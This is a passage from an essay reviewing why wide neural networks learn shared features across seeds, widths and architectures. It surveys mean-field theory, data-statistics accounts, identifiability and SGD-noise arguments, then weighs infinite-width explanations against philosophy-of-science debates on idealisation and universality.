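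This supports the mechanism more directly than agreement between runs does, because it shows that neurons can reach the learned arrangement without interacting individually. But the background came from a trained network, so the experiment tests whether the clover leaf sustains itself, not whether it follows from the task. The comparison was also only visual, and 2,048 points can fill a plane very easily.

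### Targets that depend on a few inputs

Mean-field theory can also predict which features a network learns when only a few inputs matter. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* reports on networks of 512 ReLU neurons that learned a parity, the product of four particular inputs out of 35, each +1 or −1. A mean-field calculation predicts that the neurons' weights on those four inputs grow only when the number of training examples exceeds a critical value, and that the neurons otherwise stay close to random. The trained networks showed this transition at roughly the predicted number of examples.

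After this point, the calculation predicts less learning than the trained networks show. In training, only 9 of the 512 neurons specialised in the four inputs, and the rest barely changed. The calculation draws every neuron from one distribution that shifts as a whole, so each neuron learns only a little. The theory matched the measured learning curves once each input had its own typical weight size, which the data could adjust. Inputs that help then face a weaker penalty, which lets their weights grow further. In the amended theory, the amount of noise at which learning starts no longer depends on the total number of inputs.

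These calculations approximate networks of finite width, and with the output scale that leads to the lazy limit, they reduce to a fixed kernel as the width grows. They therefore do not directly test the mean-field limit, but the nine neurons show where that limit could fail. The data determine which four inputs matter, so every successful run should pick out the same ones. But if neurons specialise independently, the number that specialise would vary between seeds by about √9 = 3, a third of the nine, even though the layer has 512 neurons. If the number of specialists does not grow with width, that variation will not shrink.

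### One geometry, several kinds of neuron

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) found in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* that the number of neurons that specialise depends on the activation function. They derived the distribution of single neurons in a limit where the width and the number of examples grow together, with the output scaled so that features keep changing. In one test, networks with linear, sigmoid or ReLU activations sorted unrelated inputs into three classes, one twice as large as each of the others. The linear networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, and the others had one hidden layer of 500.

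| Activation | Neurons in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Linear | All neurons respond to all classes, each with its own mix of strengths |
| Sigmoid (levels off at both ends) | Large groups of neurons each respond to the same combination of classes |
| ReLU | Three neurons respond strongly, each to one class, and the rest carry little information about the task |

The feature kernel was similar in all these cases, but individual neurons learned very different features. A theory that predicts only the kernel would therefore not distinguish the networks. To do so, the limit has to describe individual neurons, as the theory of van Meegen and Sompolinsky does. For the sigmoid network, it correctly predicted a small group of neurons that respond to all three classes.

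The mix of neurons was sensitive to the choice of target scores, which might seem harmless. The sigmoid networks learned to give a score of 1 to the right class and a lower score to the wrong ones. When the lower score was 0.1, there were six groups of neurons, one for each class and one for each pair of classes. When it was 0.5, the groups for single classes disappeared and a group for all three classes appeared. Two laboratories using the same data and architecture could therefore find different features if they coded the labels differently.

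The ReLU result is hard to explain by averaging. The activations of the three special neurons grow as √N, so each neuron's share of the kernel stays fixed as the layer widens. But the three become a vanishing fraction of all the neurons, so a smooth neuron distribution would leave them out. Their responses should still match across separate runs, because the theory gives them definite values. This match comes from the data and the penalty on the weights rather than from averaging over many similar neurons.

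### Shallow networks and artificial tasks

Most of these predictions concern networks with one hidden layer trained on synthetic data. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also tested real images, with mixed results. On the first three digits of MNIST, a set of handwritten numerals, the groups of neurons found in training also appeared on new images. With 100 photographs from three classes of CIFAR-10, the groups in sigmoid networks appeared on the training images but not on new ones. Using all 50,000 training images and ten classes, a network with two hidden layers reached only 45% accuracy, and its groups carried over to new images to varying degrees. Ordinary classifiers are far more accurate, so this result provides little evidence about the features they learn.

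Many of the derivations also assume Bayesian training, with added noise and enough time to reach equilibrium. This seems a lesser problem, because He and colleagues found waves with an ordinary optimiser, and van Meegen and Sompolinsky found their groups of neurons without added noise, though they needed a weight penalty that depends on the amount of data. They say such a penalty is not common in practice and suggest that this is why nobody had noticed the groups before.

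For deeper networks, the theory offers a qualitative description more than a set of predictions. *Generalization and infinite width* (Vaintrob, 2026), a commentary on the learnability theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni, describes each neuron in a layer as having a job. The weight between two neurons is random, but its distribution depends only on their jobs, and the possible jobs depend on the training data. In a network that learns a logical circuit, the jobs would correspond to the circuit's gates. Vaintrob reports seeing roughly this in networks that learn a task built from exclusive-or operations.

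### More features than neurons

None of these tasks forces a layer into superposition, whereas many researchers believe language modelling does. Superposition arises because neurons are scarce. They aren't scarce in an infinitely wide layer, so the limit might remove the competition between features for neurons that shapes the features of real networks.

The best reply to this objection comes from Vaintrob, who proposes that a large network consists of many simple circuits side by side, each so small that the network's width is effectively infinite for it. The circuits still compete, mainly because weight decay limits the total size of the weights. If there are a hundred circuits, each gets about a hundredth of that total, as if it were training alone under much stronger weight decay. Strong weight decay favours feature learning over lazy training, so each circuit could follow its own mean-field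 limit, even in a network that would be lazy if it had only one circuit to learn.

Vaintrob and collaborators tested this on a small scale in *A tale of three theories*, an informal write-up. Their networks had to remove noise from a list of numbers in which two or three entries were originally 1 and the rest 0. When the hidden layer was wider than the list was long, the trained weights took five distinct values, apart from numerical error. When the list was about three times as long as the hidden layer was wide, the weights still formed clusters, but looked random within each cluster.

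The data were effectively unlimited, so they did not cause the randomness. A narrow layer cannot give every input a direction perpendicular to all the others, so some interference is unavoidable and many arrangements are about equally good. Physicists call this frustration, and the standard example is three magnets in a triangle, which cannot each point the opposite way from both neighbours. Separate runs would presumably settle on different arrangements, with the same cluster positions and spreads but different patterns of weights. Superposition would then make features depend on the seed in a way that has no counterpart in an infinitely wide layer.

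Vaintrob acknowledges that the reply has limits. A comment by Vaintrob under *Mean field sequence* says that a narrow network with superposition is outside the usual mean-field setting, and that the theory needs heavy modification there. *Generalization and infinite width* adds that real models are not close to the infinite-width limit, and that the theory fails when a circuit relies on one or a few neurons, as with the three special neurons in the ReLU networks.

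It is also unclear how much real networks compute with features in superposition, rather than just storing them that way. Shi and colleagues found no proof that gradient training arrives at the networks that theorists have built by hand to do such computations. Being able to read a combination of features out of a layer does not show that the network computes in superposition, because an outside observer can read simple combinations out of even a random network. A more direct test of Vaintrob's reply would be to train a network on modular addition alone and then alongside many unrelated tasks. If the reply is right, the neurons that do the addition in the multi-task network should have the same distribution as those in a network trained on addition alone with stronger weight decay.

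## Ruling out other causes of shared features

Two wide networks can have the same feature kernel before either has learned anything. Take an untrained layer of ReLU neurons with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, and two inputs of length 1 separated by an angle θ. As the layer widens, the kernel entry for the two inputs approaches

K(x, x′) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / 2π.

In a very wide, untrained ReLU layer with standard Gaussian weights, the product of a unit's activations on two unit-length inputs, averaged over units, depends only on the angle between the inputs. It is 0.5 for identical inputs, 0.30 at 60 degrees and 0.16 at 90 degrees, whatever the seed. Two untrained networks with different seeds therefore both give similar activations to similar images. Agreement between trained networks is evidence of a common learned solution only if it exceeds the agreement between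 untrained ones.

Some of the similarity between networks at initialization can survive training. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) reports that trained first layers still resembled random ones under CKA, including random layers unrelated to their own starting weights. By contrast, the early layers that Kornblith and colleagues compared resembled one another much more than untrained layers did. Because these results differ, each comparison needs its own untrained control.

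In *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Usama and Chang concluded that much of the apparent convergence comes from the architecture. But they used plain CKA on at most 800 inputs, and two unrelated layers of 4,096 independent neurons would score 0.84 on 800 inputs, so the random models may have had very little in common.

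A better control would subtract each network's starting kernel from its trained kernel and compare the changes, with a correction for chance. In wide networks, this would remove most of what the networks shared before training.

Wider networks don't always agree more across seeds. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that very wide or very deep image classifiers developed a "block structure", a long stretch of layers with almost the same representation. These blocks differed strongly between seeds, while smaller networks had no blocks and agreed better. The study shows that widening a network under scaling rules other than μP can make separate training runs disagree. It doesn't refute the mean-field account, because it predates μP.

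### Statistics of the training data

Networks trained on the same text might agree simply because the text has a strong pattern. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked this out for word embeddings. They start from a table that records how much more often two words i and j appear near each other than chance would predict:

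M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))].

Models such as Word2Vec learn the strongest eigenvectors of roughly this table. If the word vectors have enough dimensions and the table has no negative eigenvalues, their inner products reproduce the table itself. The text then determines these inner products, which form the kernel, and the random seed can only rotate the vectors.

For the months of the year, M depends almost entirely on how far apart two months are in the calendar. January is related to March as June is to August. Any table with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors. The slowest wave completes one cycle a year and is usually the strongest, and its sine and cosine together place the months on a circle. Faster waves add ripples to the circle. If the association between words falls off exponentially with their distance in the calendar, the wave with n cycles has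 a variance proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²),

where σ sets how slowly the association fades, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the main circle has about 3.7 times the variance of the first ripple. Similar calculations give an open curve for historical years and a distorted map for the American states. The predicted shapes matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

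Karkada and colleagues then deleted every entry linking one month to another from a table of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings (the researchers left out May because it has other meanings). Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also associated with particular seasons, so the rest of the table still contains information about the order of the months. The deletion changes only 144 entries, while the strength of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words.

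This theory is a serious alternative to the infinite-width account because it predicts a particular geometry without relying on averaging over neurons. However, its proofs cover only word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, whereas a language model's representation of "May" depends on the sentence. The theory also does not explain the geometry of hierarchies, and because it predicts only inner products, it cannot be used to determine whether individual neurons match.

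Two other findings fit the idea that language models first learn simple statistics of text. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports that Pythia's representations matched those of Mamba, which has a different architecture, after about 4% of training, while measures of the overall shape of Pythia's activation space took until about 25% to settle. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* found that the representations of language models and text-embedding models are more similar for frequent words. This would be expected if both were estimating the same statistics from a limited amount of text, since estimates for rare words are noisier.

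Huh and colleagues extended the argument to pictures and text. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, and each event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Two pictures then appear close together exactly as often as their captions do, so the table M is the same for both. Some networks learn to distinguish observations that occurred together from observations that did not. Their best representation has M as its kernel, up to a constant, so a vision model and a language model trained this way would end up with the same kernel. As a partial check, Huh and colleagues derived an arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in CIFAR-10 images. It roughly resembled the arrangement from language models and human colour perception.

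Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is Huh and colleagues' own example. Their argument is therefore best read as a reason to expect partial agreement between vision and language models, which is all that anyone has measured.

Experiments that deliberately change the training data provide more direct evidence. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of image classifiers, image generators and small language models on datasets with a controlled amount of overlap. In a separate test, they kept the images fixed and changed only the labels. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit, so one network could learn to name the shape while another learned to name the digit. Representations became more similar when models shared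 more data or more of the task, and sharing more of both had the strongest effect.

### Objectives with essentially one solution

The training objective can also force networks to agree. Consider a model that predicts the next word. Its last hidden layer produces a vector h(x), and each word j in the vocabulary has a vector uⱼ. The model scores each word by uⱼ · h(x) and converts the scores into probabilities in such a way that the log of the ratio between the probabilities of words j and 0 is (uⱼ − u₀) · h(x). If a second model, with vectors u′ and h′, makes exactly the same predictions, then

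(uⱼ − u₀) · h(x) = (u′ⱼ − u′₀) · h′(x)

for every word j and every input x. When the vectors uⱼ − u₀ span the whole activation space, one can solve these equations for h(x). The solution has the form h(x) = A h′(x), where the matrix A is the same for every input.

Theorists call this property identifiability. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves it for a large family of models and reports that trained networks came closer to having it as the models and datasets grew.

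The result requires many possible outputs. A classifier with ten classes provides only nine difference vectors, too few to span a layer with 512 dimensions, but a language model's vocabulary of tens of thousands of words can provide enough. The matrix A may also stretch some directions more than others, so two identifiable models can still have different kernels and different nearest neighbours. The argument covers only the layer that feeds the output.

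Under stronger assumptions, a network provably recovers the hidden variables that generated its data, such as an object's type, colour and position. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review these results for networks that learn without human labels. One well-known method trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. The first proof for this method assumed that the hidden variables were spread evenly over a sphere and that the alterations were much simpler than the heavy cropping used in practice. The theory generally assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and does not cover starting weights. It can explain why two perfectly trained networks would agree, but it does not show whether real training gets close enough to perfect for this to matter.

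### Noise in gradient descent

Identifiability does not determine the representations in earlier layers. In a two-layer linear network, f(x) = W₂W₁x, replacing W₁ with T⁻¹W₁ and W₂ with W₂T, for any invertible matrix T, changes the hidden representation but not the function. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that the randomness of training can select one of these representations.

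Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a few examples, so the steps vary even when the average gradient is zero. To a first approximation, this variation acts like a small added penalty on the average squared gradient of single examples. If the labels contain noise, these gradients never vanish, and the penalty favours the hidden representation that makes them smallest.

Suppose two networks must each reproduce the same two independent inputs of equal variance, but the second network receives the second input in units that make its values ten times larger. With the noise penalty, both networks represent the two inputs equally strongly in the hidden layer, despite the change of units. With weight decay instead, the second network represents the second input √10 times (about 3.2 times) as strongly as the first input.

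Ziyin and Chuang prove a general version for linear networks of different widths and depths, placed between fixed linear maps. All the networks' layers match, up to a rotation and an overall scale. The width only has to match the rank of the target, so a width of ten neurons is enough for a target with ten independent outputs. Networks of modest width can therefore agree without any averaging over neurons.

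Real networks clearly don't fully behave this way. The theorem implies that every layer matches every other layer, even within one network, but Kornblith and colleagues could tell layers at different depths apart almost perfectly. The proof also describes the best solutions of the penalised problem but doesn't show that training reaches them. Ziyin and Chuang list several things that break the result, including weight decay, transformed labels and noise that depends on the input.

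Vanishingly small training steps also break this agreement, because the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ then stays constant throughout training and the starting weights have a permanent effect. Ziyin and Chuang suggest that theories based on such smooth training may miss an important cause of agreement, and the mean-field equation is one of these theories. One could test this by training the same networks with smaller and smaller steps for proportionally longer and checking whether they agree less.

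### More tasks, more capacity and simpler solutions

Huh and colleagues proposed three causes of convergence. A network that must handle more tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow.

The best-supported other cause is the number of tasks a model is trained on. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or whether two lines between cities cross. The models saw code numbers for the cities, not their coordinates. Models trained on different single tasks developed different internal geometries, and even models trained on the same task varied substantially between seeds. Models trained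 on two or three tasks had much more similar representations, with a CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers, even when they had no task in common. They also varied less between seeds.

The drop in variation between seeds is hard to explain with the infinite-width account, because the architecture had not changed. Each set of tasks may have its own limit, and training on a single task may pass through more unstable points, where small differences grow, but width alone would not have predicted this. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that the variety of tasks matters most, because the tasks together have to depend on every aspect of the data.

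Usama and Chang found that the representations of 14 language models were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. If competence drove convergence, they should be most similar on problems the models can solve. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The models also shared more nearest neighbours on the hard problems, so inflated CKA scores probably don't explain the difference. Mathematics was an exception, with more similarity on easy problems.

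Capacity is the hardest of the three to separate from averaging, since widening a layer increases both. If averaging causes the shared features, the squared difference between kernel entries from two seeds should fall as 1/N, where N is the width, and untrained networks should show the same trend. If capacity is the cause, only trained networks should converge, and convergence could stop once the network is large enough to contain the best representation. Another test is to add layers without widening them, which raises capacity but leaves each average over the same number of neurons.

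Simplicity may account for some of the agreement between networks. *Representation biases* (2025) raises the possibility that networks mainly share the easiest features, which dominate their activations whether or not they matter most to the computation. CKA would exaggerate this agreement because it gives more weight to dominant directions.

### Smooth and flexible networks

Different architectures could also learn similarly if they were all flexible enough that their details didn't matter. In *When Representations Align*, van Rossem and Saxe (2024) treat a network as two smooth maps, one from the input to a hidden layer and one from the hidden layer to the output. They consider two inputs whose hidden representations are close together, so that both maps are nearly linear around them. They assume that gradient descent adjusts these linear maps directly, as if the weights imposed no constraints.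 In this model, the architecture matters only through the maps' effective learning rates.

If the starting weights are small, the distance between the two hidden representations ends up as

‖h₁ − h₂‖² = c ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ‖y₁ − y₂‖,

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, y₁ and y₂ their targets, and c a constant that depends on the architecture. Making the targets four times as far apart doubles the distance between the representations. If the starting weights are large, the final distance depends on the random start instead, as in lazy training.

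With two constants fitted for each network, the theory closely matched the training of a 20-layer network with 500 neurons per layer, and of variants with different connections and nonlinearities. But these networks were trained on only two examples. On MNIST, the match for a pair of digits was only qualitative. The theory explains why the distance between two examples might develop the same way in many architectures, but it doesn't yet predict the kernel of a realistic dataset.

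### True and random labels

An experiment with random labels separates several of these causes. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) compared the weights of convolutional image classifiers instead of their activations. Each layer of such a network combines information from neighbouring pixels and from different channels. Guth and Ménard first looked at the weights that combine neighbouring pixels in VGG-11, which has eight convolutional layers. From the second layer on, the main spatial patterns in these weights were nearly the same at every depth. This held for three filter sizes and three image datasets, and even after training on random labels.

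They then built these patterns into the network as ten fixed filters, five patterns and their negatives, so that it learned only how to mix channels. The network kept most of its accuracy. To compare two trained networks, they aligned the weights by rotation, as in the rainbow model, and computed the covariance of the weights across neurons. The leading eigenvectors of this covariance are the directions in which the weights vary most. They discarded directions too weak to distinguish from sampling noise. On their similarity scale, a random rotation scores 0 and a fresh sample of neurons from the same distribution scores 1.

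All the images were 32 pixels square, and the networks shared one architecture.

| What differed between the two networks | Similarity of the learned directions |
|---|---|
| Only the starting weights | High, and the reference for the other comparisons |
| The image dataset, including two sets of ImageNet classes with no overlap | High in the earlier layers, fading with depth |
| Two different sets of random labels for the same images | High up to the fifth layer |
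| True labels and random labels for the same images | About 0.2 |

The last two comparisons are the most informative. If the images and the architecture determined the encoding by themselves, networks trained on true and random labels would have matched, since they had both in common. If networks needed the same labels in order to agree, the two random labellings would have led to different encodings. What seems to matter is whether the labels have any systematic relation to the images. (One complication is that the networks with random labels trained four times as long, which may account for some of their difference from the others.)

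This pattern is consistent with a width limit but doesn't follow from one, because each labelling of the images has its own limit. Two of these limits coincide only if the effects of the individual labels average out over many images.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2020) proves that something like this happens in the first layer. If the inputs are Gaussian, the labels are random, and the starting weights favour no direction, then the only preferred directions in the problem are the principal components of the data. By symmetry, the covariance of the trained first-layer weights must have the same principal directions as the data, whatever the learning rate or the design of the later layers. The paper also reports approximately this alignment on CIFAR-10, with both real and random labels.

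The symmetry argument concerns an average over random labels and starting weights. Maennel and colleagues point out that a single run of an infinitely wide network would show this average, whereas finite networks require combining several runs. For one of their illustrations, they pooled the filters of 70 networks. In this case, the data determine the directions, and width allows a single run to show them clearly.

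### One limit for each architecture

Different architectures also have different limits, even before training. In an infinitely wide untrained layer of linear neurons, two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of 0. In a ReLU layer the similarity is 0.32, and after a second ReLU layer it is 0.49. These values do not vary between seeds. Widening finite versions of the three networks would therefore reduce the variation between seeds but would not remove the differences between architectures.

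Training might bring the three kernels closer together, but only because of the data, the objective or the way the networks learn. The same is true of a vision model and a language model. Simon and colleagues attribute shared features to the law of large numbers in networks with random features, to the bias of stochastic gradient descent in deep linear networks, and perhaps to the structure of the data in more varied cases.

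| Agreement across | Causes that predict it | Experiment that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Averaging over neurons, an objective with one solution, training noise | Compare the learned change in the kernel at several widths and step sizes |
| Widths | Averaging over neurons, greater capacity | Add layers without widening them |
| Architectures | Data statistics, an objective with one solution, smooth and flexible maps | Change the statistics of the data and see whether both geometries change as predicted |
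| Datasets | Shared statistics of images or text, similar tasks | Keep the inputs and change the labels, then the reverse |
| Vision and language | Shared patterns of which things occur together | Change these patterns in the text but not in the pictures |

Several causes can act at once, so the most useful experiment would vary width and data independently. One could write artificial text about an invented calendar, use the theory of Karkada and colleagues to predict its geometry, and train a language model with many seeds at each of several widths. The average kernel over seeds would show what the data and the objective determine, and the spread around that average would show how much runs vary. If the average matched the prediction at every width and only the spread shrank as width increased, the shape would come from the text, and averaging over neurons would explain only why single runs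 reproduce it so closely. If the average changed with width, explaining the shape would require a theory of the network as well as the text.

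## Judging whether the limit explains or only approximates

Even if averaging over neurons makes wide networks agree, one can ask whether an infinitely wide network, which nobody can train, explains the agreement. Philosophers of science have argued over a similar question in physics since 2002, when Robert Batterman published a book defending the use of infinite limits in explanations. Boiling is a common example. Standard theory describes it as a sudden change that only an infinite system can undergo, but a kettle holds a finite number of molecules. Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, in *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, describe a split between philosophers who think such explanations need the infinite system and those who think a mature theory can do without it.

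### Approximation and idealisation

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes two uses of limits. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system, while an idealisation is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. If a stone is falling through thin air, the statement that its speed after t seconds is roughly gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, is an approximation. An imaginary stone that falls through a vacuum at a speed of exactly gt is an idealisation. Both give the same value for the speed, but the imaginary stone has other properties, which the real one may or may not share.

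One can always discard the imaginary system and keep the description. The reverse step can fail, because the limit of a property need not be a property of the limit. Norton's example is a sphere of radius 1 that stretches in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid. Let a be half its length. The volume is 4πa/3, and for large a the surface area is close to π²a, so the ratio of area to volume approaches

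π²a / (4πa/3) = 3π/4 ≈ 2.36.

As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched into a longer and longer ellipsoid, its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2.36. The ratio is already 2.37 when the ellipsoid is ten times as long as it is wide. But the shape itself approaches an infinite cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2. Every ellipsoid tapers towards its ends, however long it is, while the cylinder doesn't. So 2.36 is an excellent approximation for long ellipsoids, but the cylinder is a poor idealisation of them.

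Something similar happens in the ReLU networks of van Meegen and Sompolinsky, where three special neurons have activations that grow as √N. Such a neuron might have an activation of 10 at width 100 and 100 at width 10,000, so it would add 10²/100 = 100²/10,000 = 1 to a kernel entry at either width. The kernels therefore converge to a limit that includes the special neurons, but the limiting neuron distribution leaves them out, so a kernel calculated from that distribution would be too small by 1.

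Infinite systems can also do things that no finite system can. Norton shows that in an infinite chain of masses joined by springs, masses at rest can start moving without any cause. Physicists exclude such behaviour with extra conditions, such as a bound on how far the masses can move, and Norton concludes that when a finite and an infinite system conflict, the finite one takes precedence. Mean-field theory needs similar conditions. Without a restriction on the length of the weight vectors, for example, an infinitely wide network can learn from the extremely well-aligned neurons that Glasgow and colleagues describe, which no real network contains.

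### Whether anyone needs the infinite system

The physicist Leo Kadanoff wrote that a phase transition, such as boiling, "requires an infinite system". His reason is that quantities such as energy vary smoothly with temperature when there are finitely many particles, and can jump only in the infinite limit.

Norton replies that smooth functions can have a limit with a jump even if every system under consideration is finite. For example, the function (x/L)^(2n) is smooth for every whole number n. At n = 100, it rises from less than a billionth at x = 0.9L to nearly 200 million at x = 1.1L, which is already a jump for practical purposes. Norton credits Jeremy Butterfield with the slogan "emergence before the limit" for this effect. Butterfield argues that the behaviour of a large system can be new and robust and still follow from the theory of its parts.

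Norton argues that the infinite system is dispensable. Physicists first work out the limiting properties of finite systems, so an infinite system that shares these properties adds no information about the real system, and one that lacks them is misleading. Norton adds that a true discontinuity in a real substance would refute the atomic theory of matter, according to which the substance consists of finitely many atoms.

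The best case for keeping the infinite system comes from biology. Biologists often assume an infinite population to remove genetic drift, the random changes in how common a gene is. Fletcher and colleagues report Michael Strevens's argument that the infinite model explains better than the finite one it comes from. In a neural network, the random seed affects a population of neurons much as drift affects a population of animals. An infinite network makes it very clear that the seed doesn't matter. However, one can trust it on this point only after showing that the seed matters little in large finite networks, and that argument already contains the explanation.

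In *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, Saatsi and Reutlinger also reject the argument that infinite limits make some phenomena impossible to explain with the theory of their parts. They do so by treating an explanation as information about how the outcome depends on other things. On this view, a useful account of why networks agree has to include what would make them disagree.

### Explaining by showing what does not matter

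In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) start from models that look nothing like the systems they help to explain. One example is an imaginary gas whose particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid according to simple rules. Real fluids have no such grid, yet when the imaginary gas flows through a pipe, its momentum, averaged over many grid points, has the same parabolic profile as a real fluid's.

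Batterman and Rice say the model explains fluid flow because a separate argument shows that its differences from real fluids don't matter, not because it shares features with them. For fluid flow, all that matters is that the interactions are local, conserve quantities such as momentum, and have enough symmetry. The argument has to show why these features are necessary, why all the others are irrelevant, and why such different systems share the necessary ones.

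The standard method for such arguments is renormalisation. In one version, physicists replace each small block of a system with one averaged unit, work out the law by which the new units interact, and repeat. Each round changes the numbers in the law, and those that shrink towards zero describe details that don't matter at large scales. Systems that end up with the same law form a universality class.

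The method's great success is explaining why different substances behave alike near a critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. As a fluid warms towards this point, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks as a power of how far the temperature is below its critical value. The exponent is about 0.33 for many chemically different fluids, and some magnets lose their magnetisation with the same exponent.

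Norton accepts this explanation of why details are irrelevant but denies that it needs an infinite system. Each round of blocking uses the partition function, which is a product with one term per unit. With infinitely many units, this product is generally zero or infinite, so the calculation breaks down. Physicists include the infinite system only as an end point on a diagram, and they assign it the limiting properties of finite systems.

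### What a law of large numbers leaves out

Sums of random numbers show how renormalisation differs from simple averaging. Suppose we have many independent random numbers from the same distribution with mean zero, and we repeatedly replace each pair with its sum divided by √2. The variance stays the same in every round. The skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, shrinks by a factor of √2, and the excess kurtosis, which compares its tails with those of a bell curve, halves. After ten rounds they are down to 1/32 and 1/1,024 of their starting values. Distributions of many different shapes approach the same bell curve if they have the same variance, and the calculation proves that their starting shape does not affect which curve they approach.

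Dividing each sum by 2 instead gives the law of large numbers. The mean then stays the same and the variance halves in every round, so only the mean is left in the limit. The particular draws therefore don't matter, but the mean still depends on the distribution they come from.

A neural network's feature kernel is an average over its neurons, which are treated as draws from a distribution. Averaging explains why two samples from the same distribution have nearly the same kernel. Different distributions generally have different kernels, and averaging can't explain cases where they match. Renormalisation deals with this harder kind of case, in which the systems themselves differ.

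In the infinite-width limit, one can prove that the shape of the distribution used to draw a deep network's starting weights is irrelevant before training. A neuron in the second hidden layer adds up N terms with random weights. When N is large, the sum has nearly the same bell-shaped distribution whether one draws those weights from a bell curve or by flipping a coin, as long as their mean and variance are the same. No comparable argument shows that the differences between a convolutional network and a transformer are irrelevant after training.

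Simon and colleagues mention renormalisation as a possible analogy for universality in deep learning. They also offer convergent evolution, in which species facing similar problems arrive at similar solutions. The second analogy seems to fit universality across different architectures better. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move through water, so an explanation of the similarity has to refer to the water. For networks, it would have to refer to the data and the task.

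### Lange's reply

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that belonging to the same universality class is a symmetrical relation. If the imaginary gas explains the flow of water because both are in one class, then water should equally explain the flow of the imaginary gas, but scientists don't explain the gas that way. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of Batterman and Rice, answers that the renormalisation argument explains why so many different systems flow alike, and that the model was never supposed to explain water.

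Lange also argues that membership in a universality class is a common feature, so Batterman and Rice's account is still a version of the ordinary view that models explain through what they share with their targets. This seems right as a point about classification, but the renormalisation argument is still necessary. Two training runs with different random seeds share their architecture, their data and the distribution of their starting weights, but these shared features don't explain why the runs agree until someone shows that the seed makes little difference.

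Lange's remaining objection is that Batterman and Rice demand too much of an explanation. He argues that a symmetry can fully explain how a fluid flows even if the explanation leaves open why the symmetry holds. This is fair for an explanation of one fluid or one network's features. But recurrence is a fact about many networks, and the infinite-width account was meant to explain why their differences don't matter.

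### Four tests for the network case

In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues advise researchers to ask which phenomena a model explains and how much of each, rather than simply whether it explains. The same advice helps here, because the infinite-width account does much better on some kinds of recurrence than on others.

The philosophical dispute suggests checking whether an account based on the limit identifies what would change the outcome, whether it still holds at finite width, and whether it derives the irrelevance of details or assumes it. Because the subject is features, we should also check whether the account determines which features the network learns.

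| | Kernels across seeds | Waves in modular addition | Agreement across architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what would change the outcome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Survives a return to finite width | Yes, if training is stable | Yes for the waves, but a full set needs enough neurons | Has no result to bring back |
| Derives that details are irrelevant | Yes for the seed, most rigorously in shallow networks | Partly | No |
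| Determines the features | Only in very small examples | Yes | No |

On this account, how closely kernels agree across seeds depends on the network's width, and the features themselves depend on the distribution of the starting weights and on the output scale.

Runs of the same finite width can agree closely even if all of them are far from the limit, so this agreement doesn't depend on an infinite network. In Norton's terms, concentration gives an approximation that is enough to explain why the runs agree. The further claim that their common kernel is also close to the kernel of an infinite network requires separate evidence.

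Mean-field theory derives the result that the random seed doesn't matter. The derivation is a proof for networks with one hidden layer, but for deep networks it uses the less rigorous methods of statistical physics. The rainbow model assumes much of this result instead of deriving it.

The account is weakest at explaining what the networks learn. Concentration would make two networks' kernels agree even if neither network had learned anything useful. Finding the common kernel requires solving the mean-field equations, which takes too much computation for a realistic network and dataset.

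For modular addition, the theory determines the features, because the waves that the network learns follow from the addition table. It also predicts how these waves depend on the noise and the modulus.

The competition between frequencies that He and colleagues analysed takes place inside a single neuron, so it doesn't require infinite width. Networks learn waves because of the symmetry of the task, and averaging over many neurons explains only why two runs contain the same mix of them. One could test this by training very narrow networks with many seeds. The mix should vary from run to run, but the neurons that learn the task should still learn waves.

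The theory derives the irrelevance of some details but not others. He et al. showed why part of the ReLU function drops out. But the penalty that Rubin et al. chose for convenience lets a neuron carry several waves, so this simplification may matter for understanding individual neurons.

Each architecture has its own limit, so these limits don't explain what would make the features of a vision model and a language model more or less similar. Van Rossem and Saxe's theory covers different architectures, but it assumes that most architectural details don't matter. A renormalisation argument would have to derive that assumption.

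Simon and colleagues reason that behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common. This is a sensible explanation by common features, of the kind Lange defends. But width is not the feature that explains the behaviour, since very wide networks of different designs can have different kernels. Explanations based on data better identify what would change the outcome, because researchers can alter the data.

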